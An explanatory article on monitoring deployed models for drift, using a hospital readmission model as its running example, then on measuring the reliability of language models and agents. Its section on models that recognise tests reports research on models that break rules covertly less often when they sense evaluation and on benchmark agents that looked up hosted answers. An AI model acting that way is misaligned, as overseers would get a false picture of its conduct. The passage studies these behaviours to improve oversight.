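A crude remedy is to divide the false-alarm allowance among the looks. Because the number of looks has no limit, the shares must shrink over time. If each look gets half as much as the last, a 5% allowance leaves 0.0012% for the twelfth monthly look. If the shares shrink with the square of the look's number, the twelfth gets 0.02%. Both rules waste evidence because they treat the looks as separate, although eleven-twelfths of the patients in the twelfth month's running total were already in the eleventh month's.

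### A bet against the tolerance

A confidence sequence accounts for repeated looks at the data. It gives a new interval after each case, and the chance that *every* interval contains the true value is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee at only one sample size.

One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler. She starts with £1 and bets that the hospital model's error rate is above 10%. Each error multiplies her money by 1.2 and each correct output multiplies it by 0.978. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

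$$0.1 \times 1.2 + 0.9 \times 0.978 = 1.00,$$

so she cannot expect to gain, and at any lower error rate she expects to lose. Mathematicians call a fortune that neither grows nor shrinks on average a martingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that a nonnegative martingale has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 times its starting value. The hospital can therefore check the gambler's money after every patient, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm at £20. To get a whole interval, an analyst runs such a bet against every possible error rate and keeps the rates against which nobody has yet reached £20.

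If the home visits have already begun when the bet starts and the error rate is 12%, the gambler typically has about £8 after 1,000 patients and £20 after 1,400. If the neighbouring hospital has also closed and the error rate is 15%, she typically reaches £20 after only about 360 patients.

A long good record delays her alarm. After 1,000 patients at an 8% error rate, she has about a fifth of a penny left. If the home visits begin then, the alarm takes about 4,300 patients to go off. If they began after a good year, it would take about three years.

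Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution, which is to start a new bet with every case and raise an alarm when any bet reaches its target. This weakens the guarantee from a limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm to a minimum average time until the first one. That minimum, counted in cases, equals the number of pounds each bet must reach. With a target of £20, there could be a false alarm every 20 patients on average. To guarantee an average of at least 20,000 patients, or 20 months, before the first false alarm, each bet has to reach £20,000, which takes about 4,700 patients at an error rate of 12%.

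The hospital could cut this to about 1,000 patients by testing against the baseline error rate of 8% instead of the 10% limit. But the guarantee would then not cover a model whose error rate had risen to 9%, which is still within the tolerance.

### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence for the lower bound in their alarm rule. The rule allows a fixed increase over the baseline error rate and makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It requires a loss with a known maximum, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and true labels for at least some cases. The labels may arrive late or in batches, but this delays the alarm.

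In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones in batches of 50 and allowed its error rate to rise by up to ten percentage points. The only consistently harmful distortion they tried was shifting the digit within the frame, although this was arguably the mildest to a human eye. In another experiment, they gave foggy photographs to a system that outputs a set of possible answers, and measured how often the set contained the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently lowered that rate by more than the permitted five points. A test for any shift would probably have raised alarms for the harmless changes too.

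The method is weaker when performance keeps changing, because it then tests the average error rate since monitoring began, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). If the hospital model has an 8% error rate for a year and then goes to 12%, that average reaches 10% only after another year, so the hospital would have to restart the test regularly. In an experiment with gradual drift, the test consistently detected the harmful rise, but conditions worsened every 200 cases from the start, so there was no long period of low error to keep the average down.

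### WATCH and conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale tracks the money of a gambler who bets on whether new cases look like earlier ones. The analyst scores each case by how badly the model's prediction fits the label. The newest case's conformal p-value is the share of scores at least as large as its own. If it is the tenth strangest of 1,000 cases, its p-value is about 1%. As long as nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so no gambler can expect to make money by betting on which values come next. If strange cases become more common, a gambler who bets on small p-values makes money. Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before.

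These martingales react to any change, harmful or not. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to ignore data shift that the system can adapt to. Their procedure has three parts:

1. One martingale uses only the inputs. When it finds a change, a classifier starts to estimate how much more common each kind of case has become.
2. The main martingale then weights the old scores by those estimates, so that it compares new cases with a matching mix of old ones.
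3. If the main martingale still grows past its limit, WATCH raises an alarm. If the input martingale has grown too, WATCH diagnoses an extreme data shift, and if it hasn't, a concept shift.

In a test on US medical spending records, the mix of people changed after the 500th case, but the system's prediction intervals remained at least as reliable as intended. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH adjusted the intervals and raised no alarm. In a test on brightened photographs, WATCH raised an alarm for the most severe changes but did not raise one for mild or moderate changes.

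The researchers also simulated concept shifts and counted the cases before each alarm. The chance of ever giving a false alarm was at most 1%. The last column gives results with two kinds of prediction interval.

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475–537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603–608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803–813 |

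The weighting therefore avoids needless alarms but does not speed up detection. With the weaker guarantee, which limits only the average time to a false alarm, the gap was much smaller. WATCH needed 156 cases for bicycle hire and the rival method needed 154, so WATCH was not significantly faster on that dataset, as the paper claims it was. The comparison also set the permitted increase to zero, although the rival method is designed mainly to ignore small increases.

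Prinster and colleagues assume that each case arrives with its label. With the hospital's thirty-day delay, WATCH could still work through the labelled cases in order, a month behind. They also assume that the estimated weights are right, so poor weights can set off the alarm by themselves. (They have since corrected their main theorem, which had omitted a condition on how a shift may depend on past data. The condition holds in the setting they tested.)

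A more serious problem for the hospital is that WATCH could raise no alarm while accuracy is below the tolerance. After the neighbouring hospital closes, WATCH could weight group B correctly and detect no change in how its patients fare. The change would be pure data shift, but accuracy would still be 87.5%. If home visits began at the same time, both martingales would grow and WATCH would attribute the change to the patient mix alone. The hospital therefore also needs to test accuracy against its tolerance.

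Podkopaev and Ramdas had already found faults in ordinary conformal martingales. In their simulations, the martingales missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case, and most still missed it when 100 normal cases came first. Slow harmful drift looked much like slow harmless drift. The evidence of a shift can also fade as changed cases become the new normal. WATCH starts with a labelled reference set and stops adding cases to it once it begins to adapt, which should help. But the home visits would not trigger adaptation, because the inputs stay the same. Cases from after the change would therefore keep entering the reference set.

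### Judging how serious the drift is

Even when an alarm is statistically sound, the hospital still has to decide how to respond. In April 2026, Rotalinti and colleagues published the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The group judges drift in medical AI by its velocity, magnitude, cause and impact.

- **Velocity** is the speed and direction of the change. Gradual drift might take five to ten years, and abrupt drift days or weeks. An unexpected improvement also needs an explanation.
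- **Magnitude** has no single unit. It could be a loss of AUROC, a calibration error, or the number of patients whose care would differ.
- **Cause** may lie in the population, clinical practice, measurement or labelling, and clinical and technical experts should look for it together.
- **Impact** includes clinical harm, duties under medical device law, data protection, unequal effects on protected groups, and workload.

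Two changes that lower accuracy by about the same amount can differ greatly in impact. The home visits lower the hospital model's accuracy to 88%, but the 40 extra errors per 1,000 patients are all needless flags, which cost £200 each. Errors then cost £48,000 per 1,000 patients, just under the £50,000 at which the model stops being worth keeping. The neighbouring hospital's closure lowers accuracy to 87.5%. If missed returns remain a quarter of all errors, the errors cost £62,500, and the change mostly harms new patients. The closure is therefore more urgent.

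Rotalinti and colleagues also propose two thresholds for magnitude. Crossing the warning threshold signals concern, and crossing the action threshold triggers an intervention. They give no figures, since more false positives may be acceptable in screening than missed cases in triage. The thresholds may also have to change as the clinical consequences become clearer.

The hospital could use 91% as its warning threshold and its 90% tolerance as the action threshold. If accuracy falls by 0.25 points a month, it reaches the warning threshold four months before the action threshold. An abrupt fall to 88% crosses both at once. A model with a true accuracy of 92% would score below 91% by chance in about one month in eight, so a warning should lead only to checks that take little effort.

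The group's diagram of drift over time shows every intervention reducing the drift to zero. Real interventions can fail, so the hospital should measure performance again after each one before it closes the case.

### Finding the cause

Rotalinti and colleagues would start a diagnosis by checking whether performance has fallen. For the hospital that means waiting for labels, and a fault in the data can look like either kind of shift. Starting with the checks that need no labels is faster:

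1. **Data faults.** Run saved baseline files through the current software and check whether the answers change. Then compare empty fields, units and device versions with the baseline.
2. **Data shift.** Compare the current mix of patients with the baseline and reweight the test results to match.
3. **Concept shift.** Once the labels arrive, compare error rates among similar patients. If accuracy within each group is unchanged, the mix explains the fall. If it has dropped, check first whether staff have changed how they assign labels, then look for changes in care.

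The analyst orders the checks by the effort they take, not by how likely each cause is. Finding one cause doesn't rule out another, so before stopping, the analyst should work out how much of the fall in accuracy the first one explains. If the expected accuracy under the new mix is 87.5% but the measured accuracy is 85%, something else is also lowering it.

When the possible harm is severe, the hospital should act before it knows what caused the drift. For a sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system, Rotalinti and colleagues suggest temporarily suspending the system, investigating urgently, or reporting to the authorities. For a slow, small drift in a screening system, they suggest monitoring it more closely, documenting the drift, and recalibrating during routine maintenance.

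### Choosing a response

| Finding | Response | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| A field, unit or device has changed | Repair the input | Few, to confirm the repair |
| Risks are too high or too low, but the ranking is sound | Recalibrate | Some |
| The link between records and outcomes has changed unevenly | Retrain | Many, all from after the change |
| The model is poor for an identifiable group | Narrow the use | Enough to measure each group |
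| Harm is serious and the cause is unknown | Suspend | None |

Repairing faulty data comes before retraining because a model retrained on that data learns the fault. If a laboratory begins to report a measurement in different units, engineers can fix the problem in an afternoon by converting the values back to the original units. A model retrained on the new units would fail again if the laboratory switched back.

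Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities with one or two numbers, without changing how it ranks patients. It would work if the home visits lowered every group A patient's odds of returning by the same proportion. If the visits help patients with heart failure but not those with broken hips, the ranking is wrong and the hospital has to retrain the model. It would need to wait about two months to collect 1,000 labelled cases from after the change, but it could keep its old cases from group B, whose outcomes have not changed.

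Sometimes the model needs no correction. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that data shift may move many more patients above the treatment threshold without affecting the model's ranking or calibration. The hospital would then need more nurses or a different threshold.

After the neighbouring hospital closes, the quickest response is to use the model only for group A, where it is right 95% of the time, and have ward staff take over group B. Overall accuracy returns to 90% if the staff are right about at least 85% of group B patients. This restriction would help much less after the home visits, because the model's accuracy in group A has dropped to 90%.

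Retraining is risky when nurses' calls have already changed the recorded outcomes. According to *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias*, replacing a score that prompts interventions leads to miscalibration. The hospital could then alternate between flagging patients and not flagging them. If a call halves a patient's 20% chance of return, the retrained model will predict 10%, which is below the 12.5% at which flagging is worthwhile. The calls then stop, 20% of such patients return, and the next retrained model flags them again.

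### When an update breaks what worked

A retrained model can be more accurate on average and still be wrong about patients whom the old one got right. Say that the hospital runs both versions on the same 1,000 labelled patients:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 885 | 35 | 920 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

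The update corrects 50 errors and introduces 35, which raises accuracy from 92% to 93.5%. Accuracy would rise by the same amount with 15 corrections and no new errors, or with 80 corrections and 65 new errors, so the number of errors corrected and introduced cannot be determined from the average alone.

A compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right, here 885/920 = 96%. Bansal and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, discusses it as a way to make updates less disruptive. The hospital has to calculate the score with current labels. After the home visits begin, some of the old model's "yes" answers ought to change, and a score based on the old labels would penalise the update for changing them.

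The 35 new errors matter more if staff have learned when to trust the model. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates conflicted with what users had learned about a system. The joint performance of people and system dropped sharply, and recovered only as users learned how the new version behaved. Even a correction can do harm, because a nurse who has learned to ignore the old model's flags for patients with asthma may keep ignoring them after an update makes them reliable.

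More training data does not guarantee a better model either. Hatherley cites Shen and colleagues, who found that adding data sometimes lowers overall accuracy or accuracy in the worst-served subgroup.

### Update opacity

Hatherley argues that updates create a problem that accuracy figures cannot solve, which he calls update opacity. Experts cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Ordinary explanation tools don't help, because they describe only how the present version reaches an answer. A doctor who gets a new answer for a familiar kind of patient can't tell whether the model has improved or got worse, and she may defer to it because it is newer or because she is tired.

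One objection is that people change their minds too, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley accepts that this causes trouble, citing shifting advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which confused doctors and made them lose trust. But he replies that a human expert can answer questions about a change of mind, that small updates can alter a model's outputs dramatically, and that one model may affect millions of decisions. The first reply is weaker against guidelines, since doctors can't question a printed guideline any more than they can question a model.

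Another reply is that only reliability matters, so thorough testing of the new version is enough. Hatherley answers that patients depend on the doctor and the model together, and the pair can do worse after an update even if the model alone does better. That answer fits the experiments he cites, but it supports telling users *where* the model's behaviour has changed more than explaining *why*. The nurse had noticed that the old model was wrong about asthma without ever knowing why, and a note that those flags are now reliable would let her adjust.

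Hatherley doubts the value of "update cards", which could list changes in performance and known weaknesses after each update. He thinks they would be too general for a decision about one patient, would add to doctors' workload, and would be impractical for a system that changes every other day. Explanations that compare two versions of a system might be more specific, but they would only approximate the models' reasoning and could make users overconfident.

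Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) hold in *Update Opacity* that users do not need a full causal explanation of a change, only enough understanding to act properly on it. They argue that announcing every update would overwhelm users with detail, while announcing none would leave them relying on a system they no longer know. They therefore want developers to sort performance into a few broad levels and escalate any change of level. Within a level, developers would tell users about a change only if its relevance passes a threshold, which may differ between kinds of user.

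In the illustration, the top level begins at 90% accuracy. The hospital's update raises accuracy from 92% to 93.5%, which is within that level, so an alarm based on levels alone would not go off. Yet the output changes for 85 in every 1,000 patients, which the ward would notice. Before the switch, the hospital can run both versions on the same records to count these changes without labels and list the kinds of patient they affect most.

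Distinct levels can still lead to repeated reassessments when accuracy fluctuates slightly near a boundary, though Ferrario and Hatherley prefer them to a smooth scale to avoid this problem. If the boundary is 90% and true accuracy is exactly 90%, the monthly figure will fall above and below the boundary about equally often. Requiring sequential evidence before a change of level would prevent most of these reversals but lengthen the detection delay.

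## Monitoring language models and agents

Before the hospital switches to a retrained readmission model, it can run the old and new versions on the same records because it owns both versions. It loses that option if it rents a language model over the internet, for example to draft the letter each patient takes home. Staff send in the record and get back text, and the provider can change the model at any time. Many different letters would be acceptable for the same patient, so there is no single correct label, and a doctor has to judge whether a draft contains an error that matters, such as a wrong dose. The same record can also produce a good letter one day and a bad one the next.

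An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a booking system, over many steps to complete a task. A doctor can correct a bad letter drafted by a language model before the patient reads it, but if an agent cancels the wrong appointment, the harm may be done before anyone notices.

### Where the inconsistency comes from

Some of the variation in a language model's output is due to chance. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Even then the output can vary. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on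 how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, which can change the text that follows.

The provider can also release a new version of the model or change the hardware or software that runs it, with or without an announcement. Users can change what they ask for. If the model drafts good letters for simple cases, doctors may start to use it for harder ones, such as patients on ten medicines, and the share of good letters will fall even though the model is the same. This is data shift, as it was when the neighbouring hospital's patients arrived.

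To tell these causes apart, the hospital can keep a probe set, a fixed collection of prompts that staff send to the model repeatedly.

| What changes | Same probes, repeated on one day | Same probes, weeks apart | Share of good letters in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | Results vary | Results vary no more than on one day | Varies around a steady average |
| The provider's model | Results vary | Results differ by more than on one day | Usually changes |
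| The users' tasks | Results vary | Results vary no more than on one day | Changes |

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a system succeeds 80% of the time on average. If $p_t$ is its chance of success on task $t$, then the chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row, averaged over $T$ tasks, is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t^{\,k}.$$

This figure depends on how the failures are spread. Researchers often report a more favorable one, pass@$k$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts.

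| System | Average success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, a second attempt often helps, provided someone can recognise a failure. If it always fails at a fifth of the tasks, retrying those tasks is useless, but staff can learn which tasks not to give it.

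Real systems are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, reports results for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task is 34%, compared with 3% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

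Repeated runs are the only way to measure how reliably an agent completes a task, and a few runs leave the success rate for any one task uncertain. An agent that succeeds in five runs out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

### How reliable agents are

The largest effort to measure these properties comes from Princeton. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the data formats, and made the tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

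Their twelve metrics fall into four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same result, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- **Robustness** is the share of accuracy that survives rewording, new formats or tool failures.
- **Predictability** here means only whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

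The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} (2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. Four outside readers found a mistake in an earlier version of the formula, which gave 0 to every task on which the five runs were not unanimous. The corrected version still gives somewhat high scores with only five runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its average score is 0.2.

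Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, and the table shows the highest- and lowest-scoring agents. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
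|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The least accurate agent was almost as consistent as the best ones because failing five times out of five counts as consistent. The most accurate agent's confidence estimates barely distinguished its successes from its failures. Its predictability score, one minus the average Brier score, was 0.81, lower than the 0.84 it would have scored by reporting 80% confidence on every task.

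Rewording requests hurt most agents' performance more than broken tools did. A robustness of 0.90 means that an agent with 80% accuracy drops to 72% when users phrase the same request differently, which they routinely do. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

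The main finding is that 24 months of progress brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The scale may partly explain the small gains, since even the least accurate agent scores 0.69, which leaves little room for higher scores. The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the choice of tasks alone could shift accuracy by about 15 points either way. The low discrimination scores are harder to attribute to these limitations, because discrimination doesn't automatically improve as agents get more accurate.

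The hospital needs a more reliable model when no one checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. The hospital could accept such a model for letters that a doctor reads before signing, but not for changing prescriptions overnight.

### Detecting a change of model

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers began to track commercial language models by repeatedly asking them the same questions. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. The best-known early result is from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March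 and 2.4% in June.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked on the Princeton study, objected that all 500 test numbers were prime. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost none prime, so neither could do the task. After Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, accuracy was 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version. The share of generated code that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the June version's code failed to run because it had formatting marks around it, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

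Both sides had a point. The model's ability may not have declined, but a company whose software ran the code directly had a broken product in June. A probe set should therefore include questions for each possible correct answer, and format should be scored separately from content.

The choice of probes also determines how small a change the hospital can detect. Suppose it sends 100 probes five times each. If every probe succeeds 80% of the time, the overall success rates on two dates can differ by about five percentage points by chance. If instead 80 probes have always succeeded and 20 have always failed, a single failure among the 80 is reason to look closer. Probes with stable results can therefore reveal smaller changes, as long as they aren't so easy that a damaged model still passes them.

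Users can check whether a provider still serves the same model without grading its outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the wording of outputs using maximum mean discrepancy, with a kernel that scores how similar two pieces of text are. Suppose a prompt used to get the answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, and now gets each answer 50% of the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.58, while two new answers, or one old and one new, match with probability 0.50. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the model Meta had released.

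The test requires either a copy of the original model or saved outputs from it, so the hospital should save outputs from the day it signs the contract. As with other tests for shift, a difference doesn't necessarily mean that quality has fallen.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Providers can accidentally degrade a model's outputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that did this to its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

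Testing could miss the early stage. If misrouting spoiled half of the affected answers, overall quality would fall by 0.4 percentage points when 0.8% of requests were affected, and by 8 points at 16%. With 1,000 graded answers on each date and a success rate of 90%, chance can produce a difference of 2.6 points. An auditor would need about 43,000 graded answers on each date to reduce that margin to 0.4 points.

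The average also hid how unevenly the fault affected users. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Others saw nothing wrong, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

The remaining faults came from updates in late August 2025. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other appeared when engineers rewrote some code and removed a workaround they had added in December 2024, after finding that the software sometimes dropped the likeliest token. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the likeliest tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain numbers of simultaneous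 requests. Whether it failed could also depend on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so tests that scored only the final answer missed them. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. All of this comes from the company, as does the statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand, and outsiders can't check most of it. But a hospital that sent its own test requests through the same route as its real ones would have had some independent evidence, at least by the end of August.

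### When the grader changes

Doctors can't mark 1,000 letters a month, so the hospital might have a second language model grade them. That grader can drift too. Let $a$ be the true share of good letters, $s$ the share of good letters that the grader passes, and $f$ the share of bad letters that it wrongly passes. The grader then reports a pass rate of

$$r = a s + (1-a) f.$$

If 90% of letters are good and the grader passes 95% of good letters and 20% of bad ones, the pass rate is 87.5%. If the provider then updates the grader, and the new version passes 90% of good letters and 10% of bad ones, the pass rate drops to 82% even though the letters are as good as before.

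The hospital can guard against this by having doctors mark a few hundred letters once and giving the same letters to the grader every month. The letters haven't changed, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the grader. The marks also provide new values of $s$ and $f$, from which the hospital can recover the true share:

$$a = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.82-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 90\%.$$

Using different providers for the writer and the grader is safer because a single fault at a shared provider could affect both on the same day.

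Even a grader that does not change can mismeasure an agent. Researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline section of τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, measured calibration improved for nearly all agents, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Graders are probably weakest where quality is a matter of judgement. In METR's November 2026 evaluations, models that scored philosophical arguments did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

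### How long a task an agent can complete

For agents, the question of how long outputs stay correct also arises within a single task, since each extra step is another chance to fail. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the usual measure. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR records how long their successful attempts take.
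2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. An analyst fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people. The agent itself often takes much less than two hours.

If the agent had the same chance of failure in every minute of human work, the constant-failure model would fix the ratio between its two horizons:

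$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.32.$$

METR's first estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons, from February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% success and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.07. The agent's chance of success therefore falls much more slowly with task length than it would under a constant failure rate. On tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, the agent would have a 32% chance of success under the type of curve METR uses, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate.

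The most likely reason is that length is only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5, for example, always completed some two-hour tasks and never completed others. When tasks vary this much, the agent fails a few short ones every time, which lowers its 80% horizon, even though it completes a few long ones easily. Another reason may be the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

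The shape of the curve matters even more at the success rates a hospital would want. For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at about 13 minutes, while the curve through METR's two estimates puts it at about nine seconds. Neither figure is very reliable. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could skew the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. This is a fair warning to anyone deploying an agent, though the 80% figures do provide some information.

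The estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find an upper limit, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

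*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest results, dated 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

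It is also unclear how far the horizons apply to ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work that METR acknowledges: software can score every task automatically, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and few tasks punish a mistake. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that at 80% success, the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. A hospital would learn more from timing its own tasks and recording which ones the agent completes than from METR's horizons.

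### Models that recognise tests

All of these measurements depend on a model behaving the same way in use as it does in tests. The readmission model cannot treat a test record differently from an identical real one, but a language model might behave differently if the wording of a prompt or the layout of the files reveals that it is being tested.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as tests or real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92 but far above chance. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were made more aware of being tested,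 and more when that awareness was reduced.

Suppose an agent follows the hospital's rules in 99% of the cases it treats as tests and in 90% of all others. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests. In testing, it follows the rules

$$0.8 \times 99\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 97.2\%$$

of the time. In use, the figure is 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 90% = 90.5%. Running more tests would only produce a narrower interval around the wrong number.

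The Princeton team had a related problem in its own experiments. Agents working on GAIA received file paths that contained the benchmark's name, and many went straight to a website that hosted the answers. Because the path named the benchmark, this doesn't show that the agents could have recognised it from the tasks alone. The team removed the name, blocked such websites, and took the correct answers out of a folder that the agents could open. Without those changes, the accuracy figures would partly have measured how well agents could look up the answers.

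The hospital can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests. It can also train a classifier to tell test prompts from real ones, as in the comparison of old and new records. If the classifier succeeds, the language model has enough information to tell them apart too. If it fails, a more capable model might still succeed, so the hospital also needs to audit a random sample of real work.

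### What past behaviour cannot settle

An agent's past choices may be a poor guide to what it will do when conditions change, even if it never behaves differently in tests. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for a competent agent that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best. They assume that this model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the original environment, and that an observer has unlimited data from that environment. They call the agent "weakly predictable" in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if only one decision remains.

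Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for half, so treatment 1 helps an extra 20% of all patients. Now every patient starts a second drug that gives them the same high blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment in that state. Treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0, across all patients, could therefore be anywhere in the range

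$$0.2 \pm 0.6, \quad\text{that is, from } -0.4 \text{ to } 0.8.$$

The agent's internal model could contain any value in this range and still fit everything the observer has seen. The agent would choose treatment 1 under one such model and treatment 0 under another, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

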